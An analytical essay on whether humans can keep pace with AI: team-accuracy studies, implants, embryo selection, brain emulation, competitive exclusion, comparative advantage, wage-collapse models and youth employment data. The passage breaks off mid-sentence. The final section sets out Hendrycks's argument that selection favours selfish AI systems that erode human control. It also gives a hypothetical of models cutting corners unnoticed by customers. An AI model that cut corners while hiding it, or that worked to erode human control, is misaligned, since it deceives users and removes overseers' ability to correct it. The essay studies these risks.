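People could improve on the chess programs of 2005 because those programs misjudged some kinds of position, such as blocked ones in which nothing can happen for many moves, and an attentive person could notice the mistakes. Later programs lost most of these weaknesses. Correspondence chess still allows players to use computers, and nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. This may mean that people no longer add anything, or that both human-computer teams play too well for either to win.

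A little arithmetic shows why the human contribution fades. Suppose that an AI system answers a share p of questions correctly. A person reviews its answers, spoils a fraction a of the correct ones and repairs a fraction b of the wrong ones:

team accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose an AI system is right with probability p, and a person checking its answers fixes a wrong one with probability b and spoils a correct one with probability a. The team beats the AI system alone only if b/a is greater than p/(1 − p). If the system is right 73% of the time, the person must be 2.7 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. At 99%, the person must be 99 times as likely. Somebody whose judgement stays the same can therefore go from helping the team to harming it as the system improves.

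### Human-AI teams in experiments

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on human-AI teams. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups. Teams did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Working as a team improved performance when the human was the stronger partner (g = 0.46) and reduced it when the AI was (g = −0.54).

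*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example of this loss. In one judgement task, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. By the formula above, this would happen if people corrected a third of the system's mistakes but changed 18% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

Most of the systems in those experiments were much simpler than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.35). The margin of error for the second figure, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the 2024 estimate, so the result doesn't show that teamwork has got worse since then.

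The new analysis warrants caution for several reasons. AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested AI alone, and the results varied enormously between experiments. Comparing a team with the better of its two partners is also slightly unfair to the team, because which partner does better in a given experiment depends partly on luck. Since Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed work, many of the models in their sample must be well behind current ones. If the loss grows as AI's lead over people grows, it would be larger with newer models.

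In two medical studies, language models did better alone than people did when using them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. When the researchers gave these descriptions directly to language models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group. The comparison favors the models because they received a complete description, whereas most people who use them would have to work out what to mention.

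*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists ways people can harm a human-AI team: accepting wrong advice because it sounds authoritative, rejecting correct advice they don't understand, interfering where the system is already better, and growing less watchful after a long run of good answers. Training people to trust AI more would reduce some of these errors and increase others.

A better approach may be to make systems show when they are likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) paired people with several AI systems that were all correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the probability that a system would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Each rise of 0.1 in that probability improved the pair's accuracy by about two percentage points relative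 to the better partner. More accurate systems leave less room for a person to help, though, and one that is right 99% of the time leaves at most one point to gain.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that this is only a correlation. The finding fits the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents did all the engineering but chose their research directions badly. A person who chose the directions and left the engineering to the agents might well have improved the papers. Reviewing or copying the AI's work seems to help less. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters who could see what the AI would have written still did worse than the AI.

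A division of labour between people and AI lasts only as long as people are better at something the task needs. That could be a long time, because AI systems have made the least measurable progress in judgement. But it wouldn't keep people equal to AI in every area, and each improvement in AI would leave fewer jobs in which a human partner helps.

### Adding skill and choosing goals

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the task and decided what counted as a good result. The experiments therefore measure whether a person adds skill to a team, but not what a person contributes by choosing the team's goals.

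Someone who tells an AI system what to work on is like a patient who tells a surgeon which risks she is willing to take. The patient doesn't make the surgeon more skilful, but without her the surgeon might perform a perfect operation that she would have refused. Her choice still matters however good surgery becomes, because the operation is supposed to serve her. The fading of human help in chess isn't evidence against this role, since people can decide that chess is worth playing without being able to out-calculate a chess program.

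The two roles do overlap. The patient has to understand her options to choose well, and afterwards she has to judge whether the surgeon did what she asked. Both take skill, and an AI system might eventually be better at both. And her choice gives her control only if the surgeon respects it.

The team studies therefore support the third premise with respect to skill. On average, people working with an AI system stronger than they are do not match what the system can do alone.

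### Brain implants

An implant can bypass the hands and mouth by reading signals from the brain. The best-known developer is Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), it had 21 participants in January 2026, and no regulator had approved any of its devices by the end of October. Some participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

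In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second for controlling a cursor by thought, up from 10.39. The company puts the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that the record comes from the company's own publication and that laboratories use different tasks and calculations, so it can't be compared with every other result. The same work made the implants more practical by cutting calibration for some participants from about ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

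Speech is faster. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports 75 words a minute from a Neuralink prototype, again without independent confirmation. That rate would be a huge gain for someone who can't speak, but it is about half the speed of a narrator and a sixtieth of the speed of a language model that writes 100 tokens a second. Musk predicts that within a few years implants will far exceed the fastest human speech or typing.

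Better hardware alone is unlikely to make that happen. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits a second for its implant, which it puts at 10 to 20 times the rates in human trials by Neuralink and the academic consortium BrainGate. But a Paradromics poster (2026) lists the company's human study as still to come. The benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, so it gives little evidence of how much a person would have available to send.

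Jiang separates three quantities that "bandwidth" can refer to: the signals an implant records, the brain states a computer can identify from them, and the messages a person means to send. The recorded signals can grow a thousandfold without much effect on the messages sent. A word may be active in someone's brain because she is about to say it, has just read it or is trying not to say it, so she has to take time to confirm what the computer has found before it counts as her message. Jiang also notes that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, while their rhythms hardly changed. One possible explanation is that the brain has to keep time with muscles. If so, thought may not be able to run much faster even with an implant.

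Nobody has measured how fast a person could send messages if their body didn't limit them, so Musk may turn out to be right. For now, Neuralink's record is close to the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister found in tasks from typing to StarCraft, as one would expect if choosing what to do takes longer than doing it. An implant could also let an AI system do part of a person's thinking, but the two would then be a human-AI team, and the person could still turn the AI's correct answers into wrong ones.

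### Genetic enhancement

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already choose between embryos using genetic predictions. Karavani and colleagues, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), calculated that picking the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better predictions would increase the gain. Shulman and Bostrom assumed in a 2014 paper that the genetic part of IQ varies between siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so under that assumption a perfect predictor would raise IQ by about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5).

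A few million people with an extra 11 IQ points could make a real difference to science and government, but not soon. An embryo selected today will finish its education around 2050. A laboratory that releases one new model a year will have released more than twenty by then, each able to build on the last, whereas a human generation takes 25 to 30 years.

Scientists may one day turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, which would allow several rounds of selection in the laboratory within a few years, but the resulting child would still have to grow up. Editing adults' genes would avoid that wait, but thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence very slightly, and many probably have their effect while the brain is developing. Genetic enhancement could therefore help people keep up only if AI progress stopped or slowed drastically for decades.

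### Brains as software

An emulation would remove the biological limits altogether by running a particular brain on a computer. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail, and a simulation if it only produces the same outputs. For instance, a language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it had none.

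Researchers need to map how the neurons connect, record what they do and build a model that fits both. Mapping is the most advanced of the three. The neuron counts in the table come from the State of Brain Emulation Report's *Research Report* (2025).

| | Neurons | Complete wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | Yes, since 1986 |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Scanned; correction under way in 2025 |
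| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Yes, several |
| Mouse | about 70 million | No |
| Human | about 86 billion | No |

The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Most of the money would be spent on correcting the computer's tracing errors. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. AI is quickly taking over this checking, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain.

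A wiring map doesn't show how the neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet simultaneously recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, even a worm's. Researchers also have to slice up a dead brain to map it, so a map and a recording of activity rarely come from the same animal.

This is why recent demonstrations with flies show less than they seem to. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon Systems had connected a model of 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body and hoped to emulate a mouse within two years. The brain model was based on research published in 2024, and the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. In September, after the release of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, people posted videos of virtual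 flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concluded that "we have not uploaded flies." He looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of the virtual flies lacked a complete loop from sensing to movement. The one playing Beat Saber had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post written with help from Claude, says that most existing brain models leave out the changes in connections through which a brain learns. An emulated person without them might behave normally for a few minutes but could form no lasting memories. The rules for these changes are hard to discover because the methods that show a single connection clearly enough destroy it.

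Emulations would also be expensive at first. The post estimates that running one human brain at normal speed would take between 10,000 and 40,000 chips as powerful as an H100. At 700 watts each, 20,000 chips would draw 14 megawatts, or 700,000 times what the original brain uses. Renting them at $2 per chip an hour would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with $7–10 an hour for each AI instance in the Bun and Navier–Stokes projects. By the post's projection, all the AI chips in existence at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 such emulations. The post predicts that human-level AI will almost certainly come first, and that even with its help the first human emulation would take at least another year or so. These are one person's rough estimates, but the cost estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for emulations to compete with AI on cost.

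If emulation did become cheap, emulations would keep up with AI because, as Sotala points out, an uploaded mind would share most of an AI system's digital advantages. The people they were copied from would not keep up, and anyone who still had a body would face one more kind of digital competitor. People who regard an emulation as the same person, or as a descendant in the way Moravec regarded robots, may count this as humans closing the gap, but people who want to go on living as biological humans won't.

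Emulations might at least be kinder competitors than other AI systems. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulated human would share most human values. But it also describes an emulated person who has become extremely powerful, and cut off from the rest of humanity, through fast thinking and self-modification. Biological people would depend on that person's goodwill, which might not survive repeated modification.

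## When a stronger competitor displaces a weaker one

Even if people can't keep up with AI systems, those systems won't necessarily displace them. House sparrows have never kept up with people, yet they live in most of the world's cities. The argument for displacement needs two further premises, that AI systems and humans will want the same resources and that the stronger competitor for a shared resource displaces the weaker one. Ecologists have studied such competition for about a century, and economists have worked out what changes when the competitors can trade.

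### Competitive exclusion

According to the principle of competitive exclusion, two species that depend on the same scarce resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause tested this in the 1930s on single-celled *Paramecium*. When he kept *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* together on a limited supply of bacteria, *P. caudatum* died out within weeks. But *P. caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mostly at the bottom of the tube.

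The standard model comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed it separately in the 1920s. It describes how two competing populations change over time:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN/dt is the rate at which a population grows or shrinks.
- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each would grow with unlimited resources.
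- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the largest populations the environment could support if the other species were absent.
- α₁₂ is the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1, as a multiple of the effect that one more member of species 1 would have. α₂₁ is the effect of one member of species 1 on species 2, measured in the same way.

Suppose K₁ is 1,000, K₂ is 100 and α₁₂ is 0.5. If α₂₁ is also 0.5, a full population of species 1 crowds species 2 as much as 500 of its own members would, in an environment that can support only 100. Species 2 then shrinks until it disappears. If α₂₁ is 0.05, species 1 crowds species 2 only as much as 50 of its own members would, and the populations settle at about 974 and 51. Species 2 can live beside an established species 1 only if α₂₁ is smaller than K₂/K₁, which here is 0.1.

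This condition does not include growth rates. They determine how soon the populations reach their final sizes, but a species that doubles every hour can coexist with one that takes decades to double if their needs differ enough. Being able to copy an AI system quickly therefore does not prove that people will disappear. Growth rates can affect the outcome only when each species, once established, can keep the other out. The winner then depends mainly on which species starts with the larger population, which favours the one that was there first.

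Carrying capacity is a bigger worry. For AI systems, it is the number of instances that the available chips and electricity can run, and that number is expected to grow. If K₁ in the example rises to 1,500 while α₂₁ stays at 0.05, species 2 falls from 51 to about 26. At 2,000, it disappears. A small overlap in needs therefore protects the smaller population only if the larger one stops growing early enough.

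Among other simplifications, the model holds the environment constant. In a lake, dozens of species of plankton share the same few nutrients, perhaps because conditions change before any one species can displace the others. The model also assumes that each population can only harm the other. But at present, people build the data centres and AI systems do work for people, so each raises the other's carrying capacity.

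### What AI systems and living things both need

Humans and AI systems both depend on energy, land, water and materials, even though AI systems don't need food, air or mild weather. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that humans could lose these shared resources to AI through competition, without any fighting.

So far, the competition for energy is mild. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. These figures cover all data centre use, including video streaming and email. The 2024 figure averages out to 47 gigawatts, while the bodies of eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts of food energy. But if the projected rate of growth continued, data centres would, after about 30 years, use as much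 electricity each year as the whole world did in 2024. In Ireland, they already use more than a fifth of the country's electricity.

Data centres use less water than many people suppose. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, about as much as American farms withdraw for irrigation in three and a half hours. Data centres also need little land. Solar farms that average ten watts per square metre could supply the 945 terawatt-hours a year from about 11,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Jamaica, or 0.02% of the world's farmland.

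Other species fit the ecological model better than people do, because they can't trade, sue or vote. Humans, as the dominant competitor, have already displaced many of them without meaning any harm. The best-known estimate, published in 2018, is that people and their livestock make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals, and wild mammals about 4%. People cleared most of the land to grow food, and an AI economy that kept expanding could clear it for solar panels and factories.

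Such an economy might also have less reason to stop. People depend on pollinators, fisheries and breathable air, so even selfish people want some ecosystems to keep working, whereas machines could manage without them. But machines can operate in deserts, where they would displace fewer living things than a wheat field does, and better technology might let people grow the same food on less land. Wild species would get the spare land only if someone with control over it valued them.

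### Comparative advantage

People can sell things to a stronger competitor, which sparrows cannot. Comparative advantage means being the party that gives up least in order to produce something, even if the other party is better at everything. Suppose an AI system with a robot body competes with a person in two trades:

| | Designs per hour | Haircuts per hour | Designs given up per haircut |
|---|---|---|---|
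| AI system | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The AI system is 40 times as productive as a person at design and ten times as productive at cutting hair. If a design sells for $10, the AI system earns $200 an hour from designing. Each haircut it gives takes a tenth of an hour, which costs its owner $20 in lost design sales. The owner would gain by paying a person anything less than $20 to give the haircut instead. The person takes an hour to give a haircut and would gain from anything above the $5 she could earn in that hour by designing, so she finds work even though the AI system is better at both jobs.

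The economics writer Noah Smith builds on this idea in the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment and a human doctor only $200. But if the same computing power could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would be wasteful. So the human doctor keeps her patients, and they can pay her well because AI has made everyone else rich.

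Smith claims only that this is possible. It requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, and he proposes computing power, since human brains don't use it. Critics often reply that computing will become too cheap to be a limit. He answers that a society with more AI is richer and spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. Using AI for anything else would therefore always mean giving up some of that value, however much computing there was.

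Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* adds that chips are approaching physical limits. It compares the spacing of today's transistor gates, about 48 nanometres, with the width of a carbon atom, 0.34 nanometres, and concludes that engineers can raise density only about 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and shrinking the transistors on a flat chip that much in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many into the same area. Neither number is a forecast, because engineers may never reach the atomic limit and can also stack chips or make more of them.

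In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Am I Stronger Yet?), Steve Newman objects that the theory, like most models, relies on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the conditions it was designed for. The haircut example makes one such assumption, that the owner has so few AI hours that every haircut displaces a design.

### When computing expands

If the owner can buy more AI systems, they can do both the designs and the haircuts. The person does in an hour what an AI system does in a tenth of an hour, so nobody will pay her more than a tenth of the price of an AI hour. Her hourly wage can't exceed $20 if an AI hour costs $200, $5 if it costs $50, or $1 if it costs $10. Comparative advantage still holds at each price, and she still has work if she will accept the pay.

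That price could fall quickly. If the computing cost of AI work fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues projected, a cap of $20 would drop to two cents in five years. The number of people would hardly change in that time. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Smith would reply that the price depends on what buyers would pay for the computing in its best use, which may be far above its production cost. That keeps the cap high while chips are scarce, but scarcity also encourages manufacturers to build more.

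A lower dollar cap on wages doesn't always make the worker poorer. If AI makes everything else cheaper at the same rate, an hour of her work still buys one haircut or two designs. She becomes poorer if something she needs, such as food or housing, doesn't get cheaper as fast as computing does. Much of the disagreement among economists about wages after AGI is about whether that will happen.

The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, derives a similar cap for a whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all work and that computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts, which does not. Computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside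 them and may keep parts of the supplementary work to themselves. A person's wage is then at most

W = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replace her in the hardest task she can do, and A is what a unit of computing power produces in its best use. A settles at a positive constant in this model. Smith is therefore right that computing never becomes worthless, but its value doesn't keep rising either, and wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow.

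Restrepo explains that when one trading partner is vastly larger than the other, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. AI and humans would then not each specialise, even though trade theory seems to predict that they would. If AI produced only designs and left haircuts to humans, designs would pile up while the number of haircuts stayed the same.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in his model because human brains become a tiny part of all computing power. He cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all existing computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one brain. By those figures, all computers together match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so human brains still have nearly all the computing power. He suggests that computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, compared with less than 10²⁸ for everyone alive today.

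Yet Restrepo also finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so employers must pay them at least that much to stay. This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison assumes an economy before AGI with no computing power at all, whereas today's workers are already more productive because of the machines they use. The result also applies only to total wages, so many individuals could still earn less.

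In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) include those machines and find that wages collapse. They divide all work into small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Wages are high as long as people are scarce in the tasks above the threshold. But when machines take over enough tasks, the displaced workers crowd into the few that remain, and an hour of labour becomes worth no more than the machinery that could replace it.

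The wage collapse happens before full automation. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, labour loses its scarcity once the automated share of tasks exceeds K/(K + L), where K is now the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With their starting values of 4.6 units of capital and one of labour, the threshold is 82%, and the wage falls from an initial 1.4 or so units of output to 0.5 after the collapse. A worker in the model would produce the same 0.5 units without any machines, so the collapse is compatible with Restrepo's guarantee.

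More capital pushes the threshold up, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction disappears each year, but never all | Rise roughly in line with output, about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
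| Aggressive AGI | None after five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many disappear early, but hard ones remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

Which of these scenarios happens depends largely on whether some human tasks will always be too hard for machines. Korinek and Suh argue that if the brain's computing power is finite, the difficulty of human tasks has an upper limit. But a society may reserve some jobs for people even though machines could do them, such as those of priests and judges. In their model, wages keep growing if there are enough of these "nostalgic jobs", even when full automation is technically possible.

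### Land, energy and subsistence

Smith makes an exception for energy, which people and AI both need. If energy were the only limit on adding computing power, AI's owners might bid up its price until ordinary people could not afford fuel or even food. He points to India in the late 1800s, where growing cash crops for distant buyers may have worsened a famine that killed millions. But he thinks most governments would step in. He now presents his essay as an argument for limiting the energy and land that data centres can use.

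He also doubts that energy will be the only obstacle, because chip plants are so expensive. A rough calculation supports him. A hectare of solar panels averaging 100 kilowatts could run about 70 advanced AI chips, including their cooling. At $2 an hour each, these would earn about $1.2 million a year in rent. A hectare of wheat feeds about 14 people and earns perhaps $700 a year. Farmers still keep their land because there aren't enough chips to cover it. If chips became plentiful, their rent would fall, but even after a thousandfold drop it could exceed the income from wheat, not counting the cost of the equipment.

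Matthew Barnett thinks people will probably lose this contest in the end. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, describes an economy in which output depends on technology (A), labour (L), capital (K) and land (W):

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. AGI systems can do any job, so they count as labour. Suppose output follows a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, the wage falls by about half (1,000^−0.1 ≈ 0.5), unless better technology doubles the output from the same inputs in the meantime.

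Since the Industrial Revolution, technology has improved faster than this, and Barnett expects AGI to speed up progress for many years. But he argues that physical limits will eventually stop that progress, after which adding more AGI systems will keep lowering wages. Without AGI, starvation would set a floor on wages, because workers would become scarcer and their wages would recover. AGI removes that floor, because AI systems would fill the vacancies as long as their work covered their running costs.

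He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. He calls these guesses, and his argument supports the claim that wages will fall better than it supports the dates. To show that growth must stop, he calculates that 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. That makes endless growth implausible, but we can't infer from it whether growth will stop this century.

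Korinek and Suh's model supports Barnett's point about scarcity. When they add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, although people never run out of tasks.

Comparative advantage does not protect humans here. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that it does not determine the level of wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if an AI system does the same work with fewer physical resources than a human body needs, an economy optimized only for output would use the food and land that sustain people to make more AI.

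Restrepo answers that AI should help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that even if it doesn't, wages and land rents together would still rise. But a higher combined total helps only people who own some land or share in its rent. Barnett also predicts low wages rather than starvation. In *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), he and two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, expect most people to be far better off because they will have other income, such as returns on investments.

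### Working horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines made obsolete. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always a wage at which they could have kept working, but that wage no longer paid for their feed. Smith thinks feed, which was getting cheaper, mattered less than city land for stables and the human effort of looking after the horses.

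The horse example shows that comparative advantage can't guarantee anyone a living, but it has several weaknesses as a forecast for people. Horses owned nothing, so when engines replaced them, all the gains went to others. A person who loses her job to a machine can own shares in the company that makes it. Horses also could not retrain, and their owners decided how many foals to breed, so the population could shrink quickly without starvation. Most importantly, horses had no vote, while people can vote to tax AI companies, limit the companies' use of land, or pay every citizen an income, and they have strong reasons to do so before wages fall to subsistence.

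These differences depend on people owning property and being able to vote. The poorer half of the world's population owns about 2% of the world's wealth, so property would protect most people only if governments redistributed it. Many people also can't vote in free elections. Both protections require courts and officials to keep enforcing them, even if the AI systems or their owners would gain by ignoring them.

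The United States now has nearly seven million horses, most of them kept for riding, racing and companionship. Their numbers recovered because people liked them. If AI systems kept people for similar reasons, those people might be comfortable, but AI would still have outcompeted them.

### Jobs so far

If AI were already displacing workers, payroll records would be among the first places to show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

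Young workers are the exception. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, mostly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment was stable or grew where AI mainly assists workers.

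Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces the written knowledge graduates bring from university than the unwritten knowledge that comes with experience. But they stress that they have not shown that AI caused the pattern they describe. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

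In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects that remote work is the cause. The same report cites a New York Fed analysis which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for remote work. Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The rise in graduate unemployment is also modest. According to Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026), the rate among graduates aged 22 to 27 is still only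 a little over 5%.

The payroll sample could also exaggerate the losses, because it follows a fixed set of firms and leaves out jobs at new ones. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares existing and new employers in American industries between 1978 and 1998 and argues that job losses show up before job creation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but acknowledge that ADP's customers may not represent new businesses well.

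Larger effects might be only a few years away. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower, while other wages grow faster than they otherwise would. Even this scenario is far from a general collapse in wages, though Anthropic sells AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

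Healthy employment figures are weak evidence against a later collapse. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise at first because people are still scarce in the tasks machines can't do. The pay of experienced workers in occupations AI can fully perform would be a better early sign, since the price of computing should cap their wages first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have so far adjusted hiring rather than pay.

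## Natural selection among AI systems

AI systems compete with one another as well as with people. Developers give some models more chips and retire others within months, so people will have to live with the systems that survive. This competition could support the sixth premise, that neither law, alignment nor leverage will save humans. If models spread faster when they give people less, a developer who builds an aligned system solves the problem only until a rival's system replaces it.

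### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are sufficient for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of their differences (differing success). None of the conditions requires genes, so they can apply to anything that people or machines copy.

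Exact copies of a model have the same weights, so variation comes from companies training rival models and customers training these further for particular jobs. An army, a bank and a household want different things from an AI system, which makes a single design for everyone unlikely.

A new model often starts from random weights, but it still inherits much from earlier models. Developers reuse the designs, data and training tasks that worked before, and they train new models on the output of old ones.

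AI systems also differ in reproductive success. A popular model gets more chips, so more instances of it run, and its developer earns more money to train a successor. Lo and Zhao therefore count an AI system's offspring as the instances that run in the next cycle of training and deployment. If a cycle lasts between three months and a year, 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

AI systems thus meet all three conditions already, but so do web browsers. The conditions show that selection happens, not which traits it favours or how strongly. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, separates two influences on the average of any trait z:

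Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here w is an individual's number of offspring, Δz is the difference in the trait between parent and offspring, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which raises the trait's average if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is change that occurs when parents pass the trait on.

Suppose two models have equally many instances, and one cuts corners on 10% of its tasks and the other on 30%. Customers don't notice, and in the next cycle the second model has 20% more instances than the first. Selection has then raised the average rate of corner-cutting from 20% to 20.9%. But if retraining also lowers each model's rate by a tenth, the average falls to 18.8%. Developers can change a model's traits on purpose, while mutation in animals is random. Much of the dispute about AI evolution is over whether these changes,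 and deliberate choices of which models to copy, will outweigh competitive pressure.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the best-known argument that they won't. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Firms and armies compete, so they adopt the AI systems that work best and supervise them less and less.
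2. The systems that spread best under this pressure are selfish.
3. Selfish systems more intelligent than people erode human control, including control over what the next systems are like.

In the first step, companies gradually give AI systems more control. A company that has had no trouble with its AI system for a year stops checking the system's work, then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones, then gives it a bank account and the power to hire. Companies that refuse to do this lose to their competitors. Hendrycks argues that competition already outweighs safety, citing the move from programs such as Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect, to neural networks, which nobody fully understands. That move shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems are selfish. The older methods also could never have produced a system that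 writes and codes.

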